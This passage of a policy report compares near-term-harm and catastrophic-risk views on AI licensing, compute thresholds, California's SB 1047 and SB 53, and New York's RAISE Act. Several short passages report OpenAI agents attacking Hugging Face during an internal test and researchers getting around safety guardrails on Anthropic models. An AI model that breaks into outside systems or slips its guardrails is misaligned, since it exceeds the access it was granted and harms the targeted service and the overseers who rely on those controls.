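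The institute also found that drug-style approval suits finished applications better than the general-purpose models underneath them. A regulator can test whether a hiring tool picks good candidates and treats them fairly. Nobody can list in advance every harm people might do with a general-purpose model, so the institute suggested learning from how financial regulators handle risks to the whole banking system. At the least, it wanted developers to document these models and their training data. Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?*, similarly warn that simply copying drug approval would suit frontier models badly.

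So people in both groups could favour approval before release but want officials to examine different things. Officials who approved a hiring tool would learn very little about whether the underlying model could escape human control, and a rejected applicant could not tell from the model's approval whether the tool was biased. A law can require both kinds of approval, as Blumenthal and Hawley proposed. In The Hill's *The false choice holding up congressional action on AI*, Okezue Bell and Marc Rotenberg, two campaigners who stressed the harm AI was already doing, praised the senators' framework as "a comprehensive strategy for AI regulation" but did not single out the licence.

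### Licensing in 2026

Congress has not passed a licensing law. By July 2024, the AI Now Institute considered any compulsory approval before release "a distant prospect", and blamed a lack of political will. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing before release, according to Mills's *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (2026). Under the order, the government instead asks developers to submit frontier models voluntarily for a 30-day review, as described in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). California, New York and Illinois have binding laws on frontier models, but AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that these centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

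The Commerce Department came closer to licensing in the same month. Mills reports that the department required Anthropic to get export licences for its Mythos and Fable models after researchers found ways around their safety guardrails. This was the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. An export licence governs who abroad may receive a model, and a company does not need one to train a model or sell it at home. But the department could require export licences without a new AI licensing law from Congress.

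Several bills would go further than the executive order without creating a full licence. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes a 2025 proposal by Hawley and Blumenthal for a compulsory government evaluation programme for the largest models. Companies that deployed a model without taking part would be fined $1 million a day. This requirement to take part is weaker than a requirement to pass the evaluation.

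In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft under which the government would license auditors instead of models. The auditors would check twice a year whether large frontier developers were following the law and whether their safety plans were good enough (Roll Call, 2026). NetChoice, a technology industry group, supported the draft in general but worried about the audits. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI" (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

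Senators were negotiating a stronger bill by September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, a power Dario Amodei also supported in 2026. While officials are still unsure about a model, licensing makes the company wait for their approval, whereas a blocking power lets it release the model unless they act in time.

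## What does each side hold against compute thresholds?

Since 2023, legislators who want to regulate frontier models have mostly used a compute threshold to decide which models qualify. Near-term-harm advocates object that the amount of compute used to train a system is a poor guide to whom it hurts. Catastrophic-risk advocates are more willing to use thresholds, but many think the current ones are too high and will quickly go out of date.

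### How to estimate training computation

A language model consists largely of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. It learns from text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A short formula gives a good estimate of the computation in a training run:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations the computer does per parameter for each token. Predicting the next token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change takes about four more.

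Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is therefore 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is nearly four times the 10^25 threshold in the European Union's AI Act, but less than half of the 10^26 threshold in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023.

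Operations can also be counted from the hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that an NVIDIA A100, a common AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that speed, Meta's run would have taken 10,000 of these chips about 20 weeks. In practice it would have taken longer, because chips rarely run at full speed.

The formula covers pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge mass of text. Developers then improve the model, for example by fine-tuning it on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the computation, but Heim and Koessler report that such later improvements can help a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training computation would. They would still exclude this work from the count because developers repeat it many times and would have to keep recalculating, but the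 EU's lawmakers preferred to include it.

### What the lines require

Under the AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, but does not need permission to train it. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), the risks developers must address include both loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights, so each group of critics has something to gain from the threshold.

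These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

Executive Order 14110 required less of companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations. They had to tell the government, report how they were protecting the model from theft, and share the results of tests in which people tried to make it misbehave. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and no compulsory federal threshold has replaced it. His June 2026 order provides only for voluntary reviews, and in late July it was still unclear which models would count as frontier models, according to Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier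 models*. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the 10^26 threshold, as did the state's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

### A cheap way to find the largest models

Heim and Koessler's main argument for thresholds is that regulators can apply them before a model is trained. Nobody can test what a model can do before it exists, but a company about to spend millions of dollars on a training run plans it carefully and knows roughly how much computation it will take. A regulator can therefore require better security before there is a model to steal. Companies that rent out computing power can also confirm the amount without seeing the developer's code or data.

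A developer can't easily cheat a compute threshold, either, because cutting the computation without improving its methods will generally produce a worse model. A limit based on a particular test would be easier to cheat, since the developer could tune a model to score just below it while leaving the model nearly as useful.

Thresholds also exempt small firms. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a training run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million, counting only the chips for the final run and assuming rather low rental prices. Few universities or start-ups spend that much on one model. This partly addresses the fear of regulatory capture, since the paperwork falls on companies that can afford it.

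Heim and Koessler admit that computation is only a "very crude proxy" for risk. More computation tends to make a model better at predicting text, better prediction tends to make it more capable, and greater capability tends to make it more dangerous, but all of these relationships are loose. So they would use a threshold only to decide which models to examine further, and would base most safety requirements on the results of that examination. They compare this to how American environmental regulators check whether a contaminant has passed a set concentration before carrying out a full risk assessment. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) likewise defends thresholds as an easy but imperfect way to pick out potentially dangerous systems in advance.

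### Sara Hooker's case against them

In 2024, Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, published probably the best-known criticism of compute thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her main claim, that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing". She concluded that fixed thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". People can make this criticism whether they worry more about discrimination or extinction.

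The relationship is loose partly because a model's abilities also depend on how much computation people use when they run it. A user can let the model reason at length before it answers, or have it produce many answers and keep the best. Either can make the model considerably more capable, and so potentially more dangerous, without adding to its training compute.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes two other gaps. The first is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. This can produce similar abilities with much less computation, so the smaller model may stay below the threshold. The second is fine-tuning, which typically needs less than 1% of the original computation, so somebody can change what a finished model does without another large training run.

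Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the purpose of thresholds and misdescribes the laws that use them. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks crossing 10^25 FLOP proves a model is dangerous, because the EU and US thresholds triggered reports and tests, not bans. If a harmless model crosses a threshold, its developer does some unnecessary work.

It is a weaker answer for dangerous models below the line, since regulators may not look at them. The AI Act partly remedies this by letting the Commission designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk. But officials must first find out that the model is dangerous, and companies don't always tell them promptly. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Brando Benifei, an MEP who had helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

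### Small models can do a great deal of harm

Near-term-harm advocates have the more basic objection that discrimination and surveillance depend on who uses a system and on whom. An employer could reject thousands of people with a program trained on a single A100 chip in a week. Training it would take 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP, less than 1/50,000 of the EU's threshold. Lowering the threshold would not help much, because any threshold low enough to cover the program would also cover a vast number of harmless ones.

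Heim and Koessler agree with most of this. They write that lawmakers should address bias and discrimination partly through rules on how people use AI in areas such as hiring, education and public services. Computation, they say, will usually be irrelevant to those rules. They also say that privacy and copyright duties should apply to every general-purpose model, whatever its size. In their view, most requirements in a complete body of AI law should not depend on training computation.

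So near-term-harm advocates have little reason to oppose Heim and Koessler's scheme as a whole, but more reason to worry about which parts of it governments put into effect. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can already fine the developer of a frontier model. But the EU has postponed many of the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, where tools can be biased, until December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products until August 2028.

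Attention to large models may have had little to do with this delay, so the delay may not support the distraction argument. Many governments were clearly not ready. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which national office would be its contact for market surveillance. In August 2026 the EU also began enforcing several rules that don't depend on model size. They require chatbots to tell people that they are talking to AI, require labels on deepfakes, and ban some kinds of manipulation and social scoring.

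Model size matters for some present harms, including the environmental damage and prejudice discussed in the 2021 paper "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". Heim and Koessler add that more capable models are used more widely, so a biased answer can affect more people. They suggest that regulators could combine computation with the number of users. The EU already counts users of online platforms, which have extra duties once they reach 45 million monthly users in the EU. Counting users would suit near-term-harm advocates better than counting operations, but regulators can't do it until people have started using the model.

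### Why a fixed line goes stale

Catastrophic-risk advocates are more concerned that developers keep finding ways to get the same results with less computation. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured the 44-fold saving in image recognition that Kapoor and Narayanan cited against licensing. That saving averages about 1.7-fold a year, and recent estimates for general-purpose models are much higher.

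For *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used 1,324 test scores to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They assumed that a model's capability depends on its training computation and on the quality of its methods:

capability = k × log(FLOP) + b

Here *k* is the benefit of additional computation and *b* is the quality of the methods. To estimate *k*, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, because Meta used the same methods within each generation. On average, *k* was 0.168. Among the best models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. If a model took 10^26 FLOP one year, an equally capable one would take about 1.7 × 10^25 the next.

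The sixfold figure is very uncertain. The three generations of Llama gave central estimates of about 4, 5 and 20, and the full range ran from 1 (no improvement) to 50. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the highest estimate but had no strong reason to discard it. The table shows how much computation it would take to match a model that originally needed 10^26 FLOP, at three possible rates of improvement.

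| Yearly gain in efficiency | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 20-fold | 5.0 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^22 |

If a regulator lowered the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25, equally capable models would fall below it again after only about 15 months at the sixfold rate, or about two years at the threefold rate.

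A fixed threshold also covers more and more models as companies spend more on training and chips become cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 81 would exceed 10^26. This could overwhelm a small agency and impose duties on firms that lawmakers meant to spare. Heim and Koessler suggest lowering the threshold as methods improve, but raising it if models just above it prove fairly safe or if too many small developers cross it. Someone who mainly fears extinction will give more weight to the reason for lowering it, while someone who mainly fears that regulation will entrench large companies will give more weight to the reasons for raising it.

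### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave the strongest evidence yet that the threshold of 10^26 operations was out of date. He reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. Outsiders had generally assumed higher figures.

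His colleague Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, said a law based only on the 10^26 line could miss quite powerful models, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He also said that relying on this line alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers.

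A critic might suspect that a company asking for stricter rules is trying to burden its rivals. McCandlish said the lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because he believed its training was more efficient. Other companies keep their figures secret, so outsiders can't check the comparison. But the proposal covers only large developers, so it would not burden start-ups, the rivals that critics of regulatory capture usually have in mind.

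McCandlish thought regulators should keep using computation as a measure, but also consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Kaplan's article discusses another measure, pre-training loss, proposed by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Pre-training loss is roughly a model's average error in predicting text, and it would capture many of the efficiency gains that a count of operations misses. But it doesn't reflect the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in what they can do.

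### Much lower caps

Some catastrophic-risk advocates would respond to an unreliable threshold by setting it far lower. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), researchers at MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead. Its limits are:

| Activity | Limit | Rule |
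|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Training between 10^22 FLOP and these limits | | US and Chinese inspectors must approve it in advance, and officials may monitor it |
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | | No approval needed |
| Keeping AI chips together | More than the equivalent of 16 NVIDIA H100s | Only in declared facilities that inspectors monitor |

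The treaty's ban on new models starts at a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of the revoked American one. Meta's Llama model, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, used 38 times the treaty's limit. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models already exceeded that limit. The treaty would let people keep using these models, but not train them much further.

The chip limit is meant to catch cheats. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, which few individuals can spend on chips. Running at full speed, they would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and nearly two years to reach 10^24. A government that wanted to break the treaty in secret would therefore need to hide a much larger group of chips.

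Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but they limit the computation used to train it because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training. They also don't know how much computation would produce a dangerous model, so they chose a limit below the level at which they expect danger with present methods. The treaty's technical body could allow larger runs for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving cars. Its director could change the limits immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China agreed to keep it. Anthony Aguirre, who organised the 2023 pause letter, proposed in *Keep the Future Human* (2023) that an international agency should be able to lower a cap as algorithms improved.

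Even a falling cap might not be enough. At the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues assume, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP now would take 10^24 in a little over four years. Ho and colleagues' sixfold rate would shorten this to about two and a half years. If the trend continued, people could eventually train dangerous models on ordinary home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt anyone could or should monitor. The treaty would therefore also ban research that makes frontier training more efficient, though Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

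Anthropic's disclosure makes this problem more urgent. The pseudonymous LessWrong post *Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) called it "really bad news" for agreements that depend on monitoring chips, because a group of chips too small for inspectors to notice might soon be able to train something dangerous. Another user replied that "most" Claude models need not include the strongest ones, which might still have taken more than 10^26 operations to train. A model just under 10^26 would be nearly a hundred times over the treaty's limit, so the disclosure does not show that the limit is already too high, but it does suggest that governments have less time to put one in place.

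### One complaint, two remedies

Hooker, near-term-harm advocates, and Scher and colleagues all think that training computation is a poor measure of danger. Near-term-harm advocates conclude that governments should look directly at what companies do with AI and at how much power the largest companies have. Scher and colleagues conclude that governments therefore need a very large margin of safety. Lowering a threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would partly satisfy Scher and colleagues, but would do little for somebody whose employer uses a small, biased program.

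The draft treaty would do little for that person either, since it deliberately preserves access to existing AI. Employers could keep using the same hiring software, and police the same face recognition. Near-term-harm advocates might also object that the treaty would let governments track researchers and concentrate AI chips in fewer places. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse these powers, but they think the present race is worse because it might leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence.

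Rules on use would miss other cases, such as the agents that attacked Hugging Face during a test. A rule covering everything a large AI company does, including internal tests, could deal with such attacks and with many of the problems that near-term-harm advocates care about. It would not go out of date as training became more efficient, but it could miss a small company that learned to build a very capable model cheaply.

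## Who supported and who opposed California's SB 1047?

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest AI models guard against catastrophes. Catastrophic-risk advocates promoted it, and most of the large technology companies fought it. Among organisations concerned with present harms, more supported the bill than opposed it, though some asked for big changes. This is not what we would expect if the two groups of critics simply opposed each other's proposals.

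### What the bill required

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the bill in February 2024. It dealt mainly with how companies develop their models, whereas other state proposals dealt with harmful results of AI such as misinformation and discrimination (Carnegie Endowment, 2024).

The June version of the bill, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) analysed, covered new models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing to train. The most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth of that computation, so the bill applied to no model then on the market. It aimed to prevent "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The term also covered mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from serious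 crimes that an AI committed on its own.

Before training a model this large, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, make sure it could be shut down and write a safety protocol. Before release, they would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, and they could not have released it if the risk was unreasonable. The bill would also have required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and barred them from punishing employees who reported violations. Wiener also included a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups.

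From 2028, the bill would have required developers to get a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before releasing a model. This is fairly close to licensing, though the committee insisted it was not licensing, since no official had to approve a model.

In August Wiener weakened the bill, partly at the suggestion of Anthropic, according to Consumer Watchdog's *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor*. The main changes come from Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for one of the bill's sponsors:

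| | June 2024 | After the August amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for developers | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing state agency, under a nine-member board |
| Civil penalties | For any violation | Only if a violation causes harm or an imminent threat to public safety |
| Statements of compliance | Under penalty of perjury | No new criminal liability |
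| Safety protocols | Sent to the new division | Published, with redactions |
| Fine-tuning a covered model | Duties from 3 × 10^25 operations | No duties below $10 million of computing |

### Who took which side

The bill had three sponsors: the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the 2023 extinction statement; Encode Justice, a youth group; and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic justice. Their press release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), lists a very mixed set of supporters, including the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, unions of service, food and iron workers, the National Organization for Women, the Latino Community Foundation, and more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" in *Letter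 to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*.

Supporters of SB 1047 did not need to agree about whether AI could cause human extinction. *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024), a sympathetic account, reports that Wiener and leaders of two of the sponsoring groups focused far more on catastrophes well short of extinction. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action said the question was who decides what the safety standards will be. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *In Support of SB 1047* that readers could support the bill without being "a Yudkowskyan doomer." This is close to what Cass Sunstein called an incompletely theorized agreement, because a union could back the bill to restrain powerful employers and a safety researcher could back it to prevent a pandemic.

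Google, Meta, OpenAI, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and trade groups such as TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 1047. CalChamber (2024) also cited opposition from the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and academics from seven University of California campuses. Andreessen Horowitz had recently invested in Li's start-up, according to Lovely, though that doesn't explain the other academics' opposition.

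In Mozilla's *SB 1047 Letter* (2024), open-source AI developers Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face supported the goal of responsible development but wanted changes to protect people who share models freely. Mozilla was still unhappy after the August amendments, objecting in its *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) that officials could set the compute thresholds without any duty to update them as AI proved safe. It asked Governor Gavin Newsom to pursue alternatives that dealt with "concrete AI risks".

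Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it so that the state could not enforce safety standards before harm occurred. After the amendments, Anthropic judged the bill good on balance. Elon Musk, who by then owned an AI company, praised it.

This line-up fits poorly with the theory that big AI companies want safety rules to shut out smaller rivals. OpenAI's Sam Altman had asked the Senate for licensing in 2023, but the company opposed SB 1047, which required less, saying that the federal government should handle serious AI risks. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, complained that the bill would entrench the largest developers, but two of those developers, Google and Meta, were trying to defeat it.

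Two members of Congress, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), made a better version of the complaint. They argued that if only a few major firms had to comply, those firms might come to influence the regulator and protect their power. This could happen even if the firms had opposed the law.

### Where near-term-harm advocates stood

Accountable Tech was probably the clearest supporter of SB 1047 among groups known for criticising big technology companies over present harms. In 2023 it joined the AI Now Institute in demanding that companies prove their systems harmless. In 2024 more than 7,000 people signed its petition for the bill. Its director, Nicole Gill, called the veto "a massive giveaway to Big Tech companies" in the group's *Statement on Gov. Newsom's Veto of California's Landmark AI Safety Bill* (2024).

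The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group, criticized the bill in a March 2024 letter. It made the distraction argument, writing that a focus on long-term catastrophe "pulls attention away from AI-enabled harms that are directly before us" (EFF 2024). It also thought the bill's vague definitions would leave only the richest companies able to comply. It objected to criminal penalties for developers who failed to predict the future, and to a rule requiring companies that rent out computing power to keep records on certain customers for seven years and give them to the authorities on request.

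EFF called its position "support if amended", and in June the committee listed both EFF and Oakland Privacy that way. But EFF wanted the bill cut down to its CalCompute provisions, which would have removed nearly everything that catastrophic-risk advocates cared about. Wiener's August changes addressed EFF's complaint about criminal penalties but did not reduce the bill to CalCompute.

It is harder to tell where the best-known sceptics stood. The committee's list of supporters and opponents did not include AI Now, Timnit Gebru's institute (DAIR) or TechEquity, although the committee quoted TechEquity's principles for AI policy. The list includes only those who had registered a position by June 2024, so their absence doesn't prove that they were neutral.

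Opponents cited the sceptics anyway. Lofgren and Eshoo wrote that testimony by Emily Bender had "directly contradicted" many assumptions behind SB 1047. Bender testified in October 2023, four months before Wiener introduced the bill. She may well have disliked the bill, but her testimony shows only that she disagreed with a premise many of its supporters held. Accountable Tech's petition is much better evidence of a near-term-harm group's position.

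Stanford law professor Mark Lemley rejected the same premise when discussing the bill. He thought the risk of rogue AI was "significantly overstated" and that people were mistaking a system's ability to sound intelligent for real intelligence (Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?*).

### Too weak to be worth passing?

The August amendments created a different group of critics, who liked the original idea but thought Wiener had conceded too much. Eleveld and Jaisimha (2024) wrote *California SB 1047* for the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for companies to disclose their training data. They had admired the first version even though it did nothing about training data. After the amendments, they said, the state could sue a developer only after a disaster, like an oil company that faces no penalty for negligence until there is a spill. This criticism was slightly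 unfair, since Calvin's summary shows that the state could still act on an imminent threat to public safety.

Eleveld and Jaisimha also feared that legislators would believe SB 1047 "took care of all that" and ignore AI in later sessions. This is the same reasoning as in the invented example of a weak law and a strong one. However, they did not ask for a veto, and they hoped legislators would build on the bill if it passed.

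Gary Marcus, who had signed the pause letter, thought the bill's defeat would do more damage than a weak law. In *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, he called the bill too narrow because it did too little about non-catastrophic harms, and said the late changes broke his heart. He also quoted the technology ethicist Carissa Véliz, who had listed what the amendments removed. But he predicted that if the bill failed, people would conclude that big technology companies always win, and later state and federal efforts would suffer.

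Many catastrophic-risk advocates were also disappointed. Lovely cites a Vox report that safety groups had expected Anthropic to welcome more oversight and were dismayed when it asked for less. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz saw "both strict improvements and big compromises" in the August text (thezvi, in *AI #78*). These advocates still preferred the weaker bill to none. Anthony Aguirre, who had organised the pause letter, called the veto "incredibly disappointing" in the Future of Life Institute's statement (Aguirre (2024)), even though the bill would not have paused AI development.

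### How the near-term argument reached the governor

On 7 August 2024 Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat who represented much of Silicon Valley in Congress, wrote to Wiener that the bill was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She said it largely ignored misinformation, discrimination, sexual deepfakes, environmental damage and lost jobs. She also thought the tests developers would need did not yet exist, and that making developers liable for misuse would end the free release of models.

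Two days later, the L.A. Area Chamber (2024), a business group, praised Lofgren and made the same complaint in nearly the same words. Like Lofgren, it listed misinformation, discrimination and jobs as neglected problems, but it left out deepfakes and the environment.

NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), signed by eight organisations, called the harms the bill addressed "entirely theoretical" and said the law should punish people who misuse AI, not regulate its development. Earlier, in April, the California Chamber of Commerce had complained to the Senate Judiciary Committee that the bill equated a model's size with its risk, even though smaller models could be far more dangerous. Critics focused on AI's near-term harms make a similar objection to compute thresholds.

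One way to test such arguments is to see how the people who make them respond to bills on discrimination. Legislators considered roughly 50 AI bills that year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024). One of them, AB 2930, dealt with discriminatory algorithms. Consumer Watchdog reports that legislators weakened it at the same stage as SB 1047, and it did not become law. Andreessen Horowitz, which had opposed SB 1047, later objected to a similar bill on automated decisions. For this firm at least, concern about how AI is used seems to have been a reason to reject SB 1047 but not to support anything stricter. That doesn't make Lofgren's description of SB 1047 wrong, since the bill did nothing about discrimination.

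The Senate approved an earlier version of SB 1047 by 32–1, and the Assembly later passed the bill by about three to one. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he wrote that regulating only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether it was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

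The first objection resembles the Chamber of Commerce's, and the second resembles what advocates focused on near-term harms say about hiring software and policing. Newsom also wrote of the need "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", a phrase that appears word for word in Lofgren's letter. His staff may have borrowed it or chosen the same stock phrase independently.

Newsom was right that a large model can do trivial work and a small one serious harm, but that is a reason to add a law about use. It has little bearing on whether the developer of an enormous model should test it for help with biological weapons. Wiener replied that Newsom had criticised the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. Newsom had a partial answer on near-term harms, because he had signed more than a dozen AI bills in the previous 30 days. The Center for AI Policy complained in *CAIP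 Condemns Governor Newsom's Veto of Critical AI Regulation Bill* that SB 1047 was the only bill on his desk that meaningfully addressed catastrophic risk.

### Two weaker laws

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to propose better rules. The group's leaders included Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047. Senator Wiener's office presented his next bill, SB 53, as a way to turn companies' voluntary safety practices into law. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

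New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it would have stopped developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to change it. The amendments, completed in March 2026, removed the ban on releasing such models, cut the fines and brought most of the text into line with California's law.

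| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Compulsory outside audits | Yes | No | No |
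| Time to report a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if it threatens lives | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 10% of the model's cost, or 30% for repeated violations | $1 million | $1 million, or $3 million for repeated violations |

For a model that cost $100 million to train, the maximum fine for a first violation would have been $10 million under SB 1047, compared with $1 million under either later law. In both states, most duties now apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, for whom a $1 million fine matters very little.

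SB 53 lost several other provisions just before it passed. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed protection for contractors who report wrongdoing. They also let companies send the state confidential summaries of risk assessments for models used only internally, instead of making those assessments public. That last change has looked more serious since July 2026, when OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

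These concessions persuaded Anthropic to support the bill, but the industry groups Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress still opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet opposed it unless legislators amended it further.

Unions and catastrophic-risk groups stayed in the coalition for SB 53, and more groups concerned with children and privacy joined. Encode AI's *SB 53 Coalition Letter* (2025) compares AI with social media, which it says caused grave harm by running "unregulated over our children for over a decade". The signatories included Common Sense Media, the Center for Digital Democracy and Mothers Against Media Addiction. SB 53 does little directly for children using chatbots, so these groups seem to have cared more about establishing that the state can regulate AI companies at all.

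SB 53, which Newsom later signed, casts doubt on his reasons for vetoing SB 1047. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and also has no special rules for high-risk uses. It differs mainly in that it requires less of companies. Marcus was too pessimistic in predicting that a defeat would ruin later efforts, since two states passed laws within about 15 months of the veto. But both laws were weaker than SB 1047, which he had already thought too weak, and nobody can know whether SB 1047 would have led to something stronger.

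SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog that had signed the coalition letter, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework called for. OpenAI denied this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. The dispute points to a weakness in laws that hold a company to its published promises. A company that promises less, or more vaguely, is less likely to break the law.

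New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will start with a threshold of 10^26 operations, which even Anthropic now considers too high.

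## Why did both sides resist federal limits on state AI laws?

States have passed most of the binding AI rules in the United States because Congress has passed very few. Since May 2025, Republican leaders in Congress and the White House have tried several times to preempt state AI laws, which means overriding or blocking them with a federal law or order. Near-term-harm advocates and catastrophic-risk advocates have both opposed these attempts, sometimes in the same letter.

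Preemption does not always weaken regulation. Congress can set a national minimum that states may exceed, or a single national standard that they may not exceed. It can also bar states from regulating while setting no federal rule of its own, as House Republicans proposed in 2025.

### Three attempts in 2025

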